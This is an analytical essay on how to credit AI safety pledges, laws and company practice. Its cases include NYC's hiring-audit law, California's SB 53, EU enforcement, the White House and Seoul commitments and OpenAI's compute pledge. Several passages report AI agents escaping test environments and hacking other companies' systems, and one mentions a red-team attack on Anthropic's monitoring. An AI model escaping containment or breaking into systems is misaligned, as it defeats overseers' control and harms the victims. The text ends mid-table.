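Reviews that change no product are a good argument for crediting only results. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) gives another example. Nestlé made substantial efforts to monitor and remedy child labour among its cocoa suppliers, including local training, but many years later it had not substantially reduced child labour on the farms. A reviewer who credits practice would give Nestlé credit for the monitoring, while one who credits only results would give it very little because the monitoring had barely helped the children.

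Wijen goes further and argues that strict compliance can make the rules' goal harder to achieve. In fields that outsiders struggle to observe, the uniform rules and strong incentives that stop firms from pretending to comply can also stop them from adapting to local conditions.

A developer can run a safety test exactly as promised and still release a model the test was meant to catch. Suppose a developer promises to give every new model ten attempts at planning a dangerous laboratory procedure, and to hold back any model that succeeds even once. Its newest model succeeds in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the model has an 82% chance of failing all ten, so the developer will probably record a pass and release it. A user who makes 200 attempts then has a 98% chance of at least one success.

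One of the developer's engineers might notice the problem and ask for a week to design a better test. If a regulator fines companies for skipping the listed test, and reviewers credit them for completing it, the engineer's manager has little reason to agree. Giving credit for compliance can therefore discourage better tests, just as enforcement can. The ten attempts are still useful, since they would very likely catch a model that succeeded half the time. But a reviewer who saw only that the developer had kept its promise would give the developer full credit for a test that had missed the danger.

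Wijen thinks that better rules can reduce this conflict but not remove it. He suggests designing rules with the whole system in mind, encouraging firms to adopt the goal as their own, and developing separate rules for special circumstances. A rule for AI testing based on this approach might require developers to show that their test would have found a dangerous ability, but let them choose the number of attempts. Such a rule would be harder to check, and a developer acting in bad faith could exploit it.

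Athanasopoulou and colleagues offer some evidence for Wijen's argument. They compared four multinational companies, using 81 interviews and 70 documents. The two companies whose social programmes more often achieved their goals investigated local conditions and adapted their practices to them. The other two concentrated on making practices consistent across the company. Four companies are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers judged success by the accounts of managers and of intended beneficiaries or their representatives. They add that outsiders find experimentation harder to evaluate than consistency. If the pattern holds for AI developers, the most effective tests may also be the hardest to compare with a written promise.

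Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to treating ineffective practice as a kind of decoupling. A company that only pretends to follow a policy risks its legitimacy if somebody looks closely, whereas a company that follows a policy that doesn't work has a technical problem, which calls for better design. This distinction is useful for assigning credit. A developer that ran a weak test in good faith did what it promised, and much of the responsibility for the missed danger lies with whoever designed the test. In AI, the designer will often be the same company, because developers write their own frameworks.

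Haack and Schoeneborn also argue that companies and their critics keep renegotiating goals, and often discover what they want only after seeing what is possible. This makes a results-only rule hard to apply, because it needs a settled goal to measure against. For example, a developer might promise "safe" releases when the main worry is biological weapons, and critics might judge it two years later on whether its models can hack into banks. A reviewer can reduce this problem by writing down the goal when the company adopts its written commitment, and by recording later changes separately.

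### Disasters that do not happen

Results are easiest to credit when the harm is common. If a company installs a filter to block fraud, it can compare how many fraudulent requests succeed before and after. But safety frameworks largely address harms that may never have happened, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help. Years without such an attack are very weak evidence that a safeguard against it works.

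Suppose a safeguard, if it works, halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the safeguard does nothing and 95% if it works. A reviewer who sees ten years without one should raise the odds that the safeguard works by only about 5%. A reviewer who started at even odds would need roughly 600 such years to reach odds of 20 to 1. Over ten years, a reckless company with no safeguards would most likely have the same clean record as a careful one, and a careful company could suffer a disaster through bad luck.

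Someone who wants to credit only results could use smaller results that arrive sooner, such as near misses or the outcomes of staged attacks. The METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems, for example, revealed vulnerabilities without waiting for a real attack. Staged attacks are probably the best evidence available for many safeguards, but their results depend on the attackers' skill, and a system that withstands three weeks of attack may not withstand a year. Counts of near misses are harder to interpret, since a rise could mean that safeguards have got worse or that staff have got better at noticing failures.

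Another option is to credit a safeguard with the reduction in risk that one could reasonably expect from it. This is sensible, but it gives up the strict view that only results earn credit. To estimate the reduction, a reviewer has to examine what staff do, how well the tests find dangerous abilities and what happens when a test finds one. The reviewer is then assessing practice, though in a more demanding way than checking whether the company kept its promise.

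Crediting only observed results is therefore unworkable for rare catastrophes. It remains reasonable for common harms, and the results-based objection to crediting practice is a good one. In the example of the ten attempts, a reviewer would need to ask whether the developer ran the test and whether the test could have found the danger.

### Where the three views disagree

All three views lead to much the same answer when a company signs a pledge, hires a testing team because of it, and the team finds and fixes a dangerous flaw. The views differ on enforcement, follow-through, later weakening, visibility and causation.

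If nobody enforces a law requiring audits, its sponsors have still got a text adopted, but on the practice view they earn credit only if the law leads companies to run audits anyway. If a company keeps six of its ten promises, someone who credits texts has already given credit for all ten, while someone who credits results needs to know whether the six were the ones that reduced the risk. A company might also promise testing, carry it out for two years, and then weaken the promise. Those who credited the promise must then decide whether to take the credit back, while those who credit practice can still credit the two years of testing.

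The main strength of crediting the text is that outsiders can see it. Crediting practice or results has a serious weakness here, because a company may keep its best safeguards secret and outsiders may misjudge the rest. Under all three views, it is hard to tell whether a pledge caused anything. A company that already ran good tests before it signed a pledge would have the text, the practice and perhaps the result, even if the pledge changed nothing.

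## Do laws change practice when nobody enforces them?

A company that breaks a pledge risks embarrassment, while one that breaks a law may also be fined. The sponsors of a law therefore have a stronger claim to credit than the people behind a pledge, provided that somebody checks whether companies obey. Without those checks, a company can ignore a law almost as safely as a pledge. Few AI laws are old enough for anyone to have studied whether companies do so, but New York City's law on hiring software has been in force since July 2023.

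### New York City's law on hiring software

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates what it calls automated employment decision tools, and lists eighteen council members as sponsors. One of them, Laurie Cumbo, had proposed such a law in early 2020. After the law passed, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection twice delayed its start while writing the detailed rules. No other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial software.

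The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes three duties for an employer that uses such a tool. The employer must hire an independent auditor each year to check the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

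The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.70. By a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4, keep using the software and still comply, although it might be breaking federal law.

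*Null Compliance* (2024), a Cornell University study, examined employers' practices about four months after the law took effect. The researchers trained 155 students to search the websites and job listings of 391 employers as a determined applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

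The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants. Even so, the numbers are very low for a law that its supporters expected to make a widespread practice visible to the public.

### Why a missing audit proves so little

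The researchers did not conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two banks rent the same scoring software. One gives the score 60% of the weight in its decisions and an interview 40%, while the other reverses the weights. Only the first bank needs an audit, and nobody outside either bank can see the weights.

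The researchers call this situation null compliance. An outsider finds no evidence that an employer has complied, but cannot tell whether the employer had to. They list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but is keeping it private.
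- It sends notices by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are breaches and others are perfectly lawful.

The compliance rate cannot be calculated without the missing information. If the law covered all 267 employers with jobs in the city, the 14 audits would put the rate at 5%. If it covered only 20 employers, including all 14 that posted audits, the rate would be 70%. An employer may also publish an audit the law does not require, perhaps to look responsible. One employer in the study posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer above it that the law did not cover its tool.

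Consumer Reports emailed the employers to help the researchers, and 26 replied, 23 of them saying that the law did not apply to them. Another employer had stopped using hiring tools for jobs in New York City to comply, but still used them elsewhere. The law had changed this employer's practice, yet its website would have looked the same if it had ignored the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also describes employers that avoided the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law.

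These employers matter when assigning credit because a count of published audits leaves them out. They may not have made hiring fairer, since the human recruiters who replaced the software may be more biased than it was, and no law requires employers to publish audits of their recruiters.

An employer with an unfavourable audit also has a good reason to hide it. At $1,500 a day, a single violation that lasts all year would cost at most $547,500. If the employer thinks there is a 1% chance of the city acting, the expected fine is at most $5,475. But publishing a bad ratio could give evidence to a federal agency or a rejected applicant. One company settled a different kind of case with the federal government, over software that automatically rejected older applicants, for $365,000. A 5% chance of paying that much has an expected cost of $18,250, so a cautious lawyer might well advise the employer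 not to publish the audit.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These findings are consistent with employers withholding bad audits, but the researchers could not prove it, since the published tools might be better than average. Still, anyone who took the published ratios as typical would probably think the market is fairer than it is and credit the law for it.

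### How the city looked for violations

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, and concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

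The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence and data quality. The violations are unproven, and one company could account for several of them.

All 32 companies had already published something. The department took their names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, so employers that had posted nothing escaped review. Volunteers and students had therefore done part of the regulator's work, and they deserve some credit for whatever enforcement took place.

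Sources disagree about whether the law or the department is at fault. *Null Compliance* describes a law that depends on complaints and gives the department no power to start its own investigations. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law did allow proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. The department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That reply is weak because a department that checks only companies with published audits is unlikely to find much evidence about the others.

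The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, use outside technical expertise and monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year. But it declined to study why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints. Enforcement may well improve for employers that publish audits but change little for those that don't.

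Still, the number of audits grew. A month after the law took effect, the Cornell team had found 19 reports, five of them from software vendors that the law does not cover. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44, although these covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The two searches may not have been equally thorough, so the growth is approximate. Hardly anyone published such audits before the law, so it is reasonable to credit the law with most of the 44, though that is a small number for a city with so many employers.

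A hypothetical example shows how people can give a law too much or too little credit. Suppose the law covers 100 employers. Because of it, five publish audits and fifteen stop using the software, while the other eighty ignore it. The law has changed what 20 employers do. A council member who claims to have regulated 100 employers overstates that effect fivefold, and a critic who counts only published audits misses 15 of the 20. Neither can correct the mistake from public documents alone.

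### When agencies must obey their own government

Governments also fail to carry out rules that bind their own staff. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined how well US federal agencies had implemented 45 legal requirements from two executive orders and one act of Congress on AI. Using public information, they could confirm the implementation of fewer than 40%.

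The low figure partly reflects what agencies made public, since an agency may have completed a task without announcing it. The researchers' second finding is less ambiguous. One of the orders told agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI, and nearly half had not, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Because those agencies were known to use AI and were required to publish, a missing list was good evidence that they had not complied, unlike a missing audit in New York City.

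The study describes agencies as they were several years ago and does not cover how they behave now. It is still a useful warning against assuming that noncompliance always comes from companies protecting their profits. A federal agency gains little by failing to list its software. Lawrence and colleagues attribute the failures to weak administrative capacity, which is closer to struggling to comply than to pretending to. A president who signs an order without providing the staff to carry it out deserves little credit for the result.

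The comparison suggests that people assigning credit should ask whether the public could see compliance with a law before they treat silence as disobedience. If an organisation clearly has a duty to publish, publishing nothing is strong evidence that it has not complied. Silence is much weaker evidence if the duty is to do something in private, or if the organisation decides whether the duty applies.

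### California's law on frontier models

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a transparency report for new models. The law firm O'Melveny notes that this report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk. Developers must also regularly and privately send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessment of the risks from using models inside the company.

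According to McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers and governs how developers revise their frameworks. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

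The state keeps much of the resulting information. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of incidents, but with combined figures and no names. So during the law's first year, outsiders had no systematic way to tell which developers were reporting their incidents. A developer might have improved its internal checks considerably to write its confidential reports and received no public credit.

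Defenders of SB 53 would say that collecting evidence is much of the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims. The report says that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to assess models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. If the state doesn't check the companies' claims, it has to take them on trust.

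Critics have already made use of the published parts of the law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini, 2026) describes an allegation that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made in September 2026. In May, OpenAI had published a framework under which it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign a tier from one to three for each: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning an AI system escaping human direction. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had since released three models without publishing any of these tiers.

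OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It had published assessments for its recent models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, so it cannot fully replace the newer one.

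The Midas Project has the better argument about what OpenAI published. If a framework requires a tier for every model and each kind of risk, and the reports on three models contain none, it is fair to ask where the tiers are. What happened inside the company is less clear, because staff might have assigned the tiers and kept them private. The Attorney General could demand the records, but the Midas Project cannot, and the law gives it no right to sue. Its allegation therefore raises a serious question about OpenAI's compliance but does not show that nobody assessed the risk.

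In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an earlier dispute, in which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its policy required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It conceded that the policy's wording was "ambiguous".

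OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met it. An employer in New York City has similar freedom when it decides how much weight its software carries. The main difference is that California's regulator can obtain internal documents and go to court, so a developer's reading of its own framework need not be final. How much that matters depends on whether the Attorney General has staff who understand the technology. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", which suggests that it did not yet have enough.

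California's SB 53 seems to have helped produce OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, which OpenAI describes as "focused on specific regulatory obligations". The framework's contents page refers to "systemic risk", the European Union's term, whereas the California law refers to catastrophic risk. Its four kinds of risk are also the ones that the EU's Code of Practice singles out. Legislators in Sacramento and officials in Brussels could both claim to have caused the framework, though on the wording alone Brussels has the stronger case. Both would still need to show that OpenAI's staff did something new because of the framework.

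### The Attorney General's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the case concerns a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous.

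In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI disputes how the state has presented the matter. Its spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also said it had been working constructively with Bonta's office, which accuses it in the complaint of withholding information from investigators.

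California is suing a developer for breaking the developer's own policies, but the legal basis suggests that the case doesn't depend on SB 53. The title page of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Both are much older than SB 53, and Bonta could have brought claims under either if SB 53 had never passed.

SB 53 could still help Bonta win the case. The unfair competition law forbids unlawful business practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones, so the state can support its claim by showing that OpenAI broke another statute, such as SB 53. But a company that breaks its internal policies does not automatically violate SB 53, which requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. A company can have many internal rules on testing and security that its published framework doesn't mention.

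SB 53's incident reporting system also did not cover the event that led to the lawsuit. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the July incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The statute treats loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software company may cause neither. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho's newspaper that Governor Newsom made a mistake by vetoing his earlier, broader bill.

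On this evidence, most of the credit for the lawsuit belongs to Bonta's office and to the people who wrote the older laws. SB 53's sponsors would deserve more if the case turned out to depend on a promise that OpenAI published because SB 53 required it. They might also deserve some if their law had made the state more ready to investigate AI companies, but that effect would be hard to separate from the incident's.

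The lawsuit's effect on practice is uncertain too. OpenAI says that since July it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions. The lawsuit was filed in November, so it cannot have caused steps the company had already taken. The earlier investigation might have. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) dates the formal inquiry to August and a subpoena to late September. OpenAI might also have acted simply because the incident was alarming and embarrassing.

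A law that misses an incident can still be a starting point for a better one. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. If California lowers the reporting threshold and developers then start to report near misses, SB 53's sponsors can reasonably claim part of the credit.

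### Europe's first months of enforcement

Developers of general-purpose AI models had to follow the EU AI Act's rules from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026. The technology news site The Next Web reported that month that the Commission could now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, that would be €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

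The Commission has since moved from asking questions towards formal action. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation would be only an early step towards any fine, and some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Act.

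The year without enforcement would be a good test of whether the Act's duties had any effect on their own, if outsiders could see what companies did during it. OpenAI published its new framework in May 2026, nine months after the duties began and less than three months before the Commission could enforce them. That timing would fit a company that was preparing for inspection, slow to finish a complicated document, or mainly responding to California.

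If companies acted because they feared the coming enforcement powers, the people who wrote those powers into the Act deserve some of the credit, even though nobody had yet used them. The law would then have begun to work before the first fine. New York City's council members can't claim much credit on the same grounds, because employers there had little reason to expect the city to enforce its law.

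### How long to wait before judging

Enforcement often comes late because regulators have to hire staff, write rules and gather evidence, and companies may contest every step. California had sued over the July 2026 incident by November, but a June assessment of the state's readiness to act against AI developers would have come too early to count that lawsuit. In July 2026, anyone judging the EU's rules would have been assessing duties that the Commission had no power to enforce.

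Calls for patience can also become an excuse, for an unenforced law as much as for an unkept pledge. New York City's law had been in force for two years by the end of the period the Comptroller examined, and most test complaints were still misrouted. By then it was fair to credit its sponsors only for what the law had done.

Collecting better evidence would do more to answer this question than waiting longer. Researchers could look for more cases like the employer that stopped using hiring software in New York City but kept it elsewhere, by asking large employers for records of which tools they used in each city before and after July 2023. If employers dropped or audited their tools in New York but not in Chicago, the law would be the most likely cause. An employer that changed its practice everywhere might also have been responding to the law, to avoid running two systems, but it might just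 as well have been following an industry trend.

SB 53 is harder to test in this way because a frontier developer usually trains a single model for all markets. The most useful evidence would be internal, such as a testing team's budget request that cites the statute, or an engineer's account of a check the company added so it could write its report to the state. The Attorney General can ask for such records, and the law's protection for employees may encourage some to come forward. The state's yearly summaries will be less useful because combined figures can't show which developer changed its practices, or why.

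## How far have AI companies kept their pledges?

Most AI laws are too new to show whether companies obey them, but some voluntary commitments are more than three years old. Researchers and journalists have looked closely at three sets of promises: those companies made to the White House in 2023, those they made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and OpenAI's 2023 promise to give a fifth of its computing power to long-term safety research. Unlike a state attorney general, the researchers and journalists could not demand records, so they relied on what companies published and what employees were willing to tell reporters.

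### Scoring the White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Each company agreed to:

- red-team its models, using both its own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with other companies and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying rewards
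- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
- report publicly on its models' abilities, limits and safety
- research the risks that AI poses to society
- develop AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The White House did not set up a way to check whether they kept them.

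Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, 480 scores in all, using evidence up to the end of 2024.

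A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored news reports, leaks and outside analysis, whether flattering or damaging. This is fair in that every company decides what it publishes. But the companies had promised publication only in the commitment on public reporting, so a company that scored zero may have been doing what the indicator described without disclosing it.

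Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363. They traced much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, and the whole team then settled the disputed scores.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
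| Apple | 13% |

In the published version of the paper, Wang and colleagues put the average score at 52%. The scores don't show that the companies kept about half of their promises.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three, and only Anthropic reported a programme against insider risk. Some companies may have scored zero because they sensibly keep their security measures secret. Other zeros may be unfair, because some signatories largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. Still, at least one company earned each of the three points, which suggests that the others could disclose a little more without making their weights easier to steal.

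Watermarking had the highest average, at 92%, partly because the commitment did not apply to half of the companies. These eight made no models that produce audio or images, but the researchers still gave them all four points. A company with 11 of 30 points, including four earned this way, would score 37%. Without the four indicators that did not apply, it would score 7 out of 26, or 27%.

Some other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to tell customers anyway. All 16 also earned a point for joining a group that shares information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute assess their models directly. Membership and direct access each count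 for one point, though direct access is probably worth much more.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Westphal and Zajac found a similar pattern in executive pay plans, which late adopters were less likely to use for their stated purpose. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' usual business already fit the commitments better, in which case signing may have changed little.

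An earlier check reached broadly similar conclusions. According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review journalist Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories, a year after they signed, what they had done. Six replied. Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reporting. The two checks used methods with different weaknesses, but both depended on what the companies chose to disclose.

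### Commitments that are hard to break

The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company whose models never passed that level could have left them all untested without breaking its promise. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its main model, which makes the scores comparable but may hold some of the July signatories to a stricter promise than they made.

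Some commitments set no standard. The companies agreed "generally" to empower their trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children, but nobody defined how much protection would be enough. Meta earned the point on children for working with two child protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers had decided to credit any constructive step, even if a company's other conduct contradicted it. The wording would also have allowed a stricter scorer to refuse Meta the point.

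When a pledge is vague, critics cannot show that a careless company broke it, and a careful company cannot prove that it did more than the minimum.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The promise companies made at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 was easier to check. They agreed to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Under the text the UK Government announced, each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further protection, and explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies also affirmed that they would follow current good practice, including public reporting on their models' capabilities and limitations.

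The count closest to the deadline is from March 2025, when METR found that twelve of the eventual twenty signatories had published frameworks, including xAI, whose framework was still a draft. So 60% had kept the promise to publish, or 55% without the draft.

METR's December 2025 count gave the same total, though xAI had by then finished its draft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and MiniMax had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not published a framework covering severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices.

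At least two companies still lacked a framework more than a year after the deadline. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to early June. The index records no published framework for Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and recommends that Mistral publish a full one. It does not cover the other six companies, so METR's December list is still the best evidence about them.

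It can be hard to tell whether a company's framework even exists. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Z.ai's framework as published and partly implemented, but METR's December list and the institute's own 2026 index both contradict this. Anyone who relied on the November table would have credited Z.ai with keeping a promise it had probably broken.

A company could also publish a framework that left out much of what it had agreed to include. METR recorded whether each of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Only six had all three, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Of the twenty signatories, therefore, 60% kept their pledge if publishing any framework is enough, but only about 30% did if the framework must also contain the main elements of the promise. The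 second figure is approximate because METR's categories do not match the Seoul text exactly.

### Grok 4's missing safety report

xAI was one of the original Seoul signatories. In July 2025 it released a new model, Grok 4, without a system card, the report in which leading developers usually describe a model's abilities, limits and dangers. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, writes that xAI did not respond to questions about whether such a report existed or would appear.

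Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied to critics that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether the results warranted more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but his questions were good ones. If Hendrycks is right, xAI did test the model but did not publish the evidence.

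The complaint against xAI rests mainly on the Seoul commitments. xAI's framework was still a draft when it released Grok 4, and the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) dates the finished version to 20 August 2025. The Seoul text committed xAI to reporting publicly on its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, but set no deadline for reporting on a new model. xAI could therefore argue that it reported late but did not break the commitment. Google and OpenAI had also released models before publishing their system cards.

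xAI did eventually publish a report on Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which covers a later model, reuses a test from it. Someone checking in 2026 would find that the report exists and might record the promise as kept. But when the public began using Grok 4, outsiders had no results from which to judge whether it needed stronger safeguards. A safety report that arrives later is still useful to researchers, but it cannot inform anyone's view of whether the company should have released the model.

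Later evidence about xAI is contradictory. The institute's November 2025 table lists the company as having fully implemented most of its framework's safeguards, but this is based on xAI's own survey response. The framework that xAI (2025) published in December states that it complies with California's SB 53. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with meaningful steps towards a structured framework, though with limited scope and limited independent oversight.

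By July 2026 the institute's panel had given xAI an F. It found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model. xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, so it may have safeguards that the panel could not see. Its earlier survey answer of "substantially implemented" is still weak evidence of practice, because a company can easily tick that box and nobody outside xAI has confirmed the answer.

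### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to research how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is computing power, which depends mainly on specialised chips. OpenAI called the team its chief research bet, but said it expected many teams to contribute.

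Others soon simplified the pledge. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

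These versions could differ greatly. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, when it made the pledge, and 1,000 units four years later. A fifth of the first total is 20 units, while a fifth of the second is 200.

Less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, including requests for spare capacity between the quarterly budgets. The six spoke anonymously, and one disagreed with the others about when the shortages began. But Leike also wrote publicly, after resigning, that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

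A later New Yorker investigation, which Tech Brew summarised, found that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI wrote that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over several years. It said the commitment was always meant for safety work across the company rather than for one team, and that the company was still upholding it.

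One of Kahn's sources said nobody had given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The source suggested several possible readings. The table applies three of them to a simplified case in which OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and gave the team 2 units in the first year.

| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | First-year follow-through |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year for four years | 20 units | 10% |
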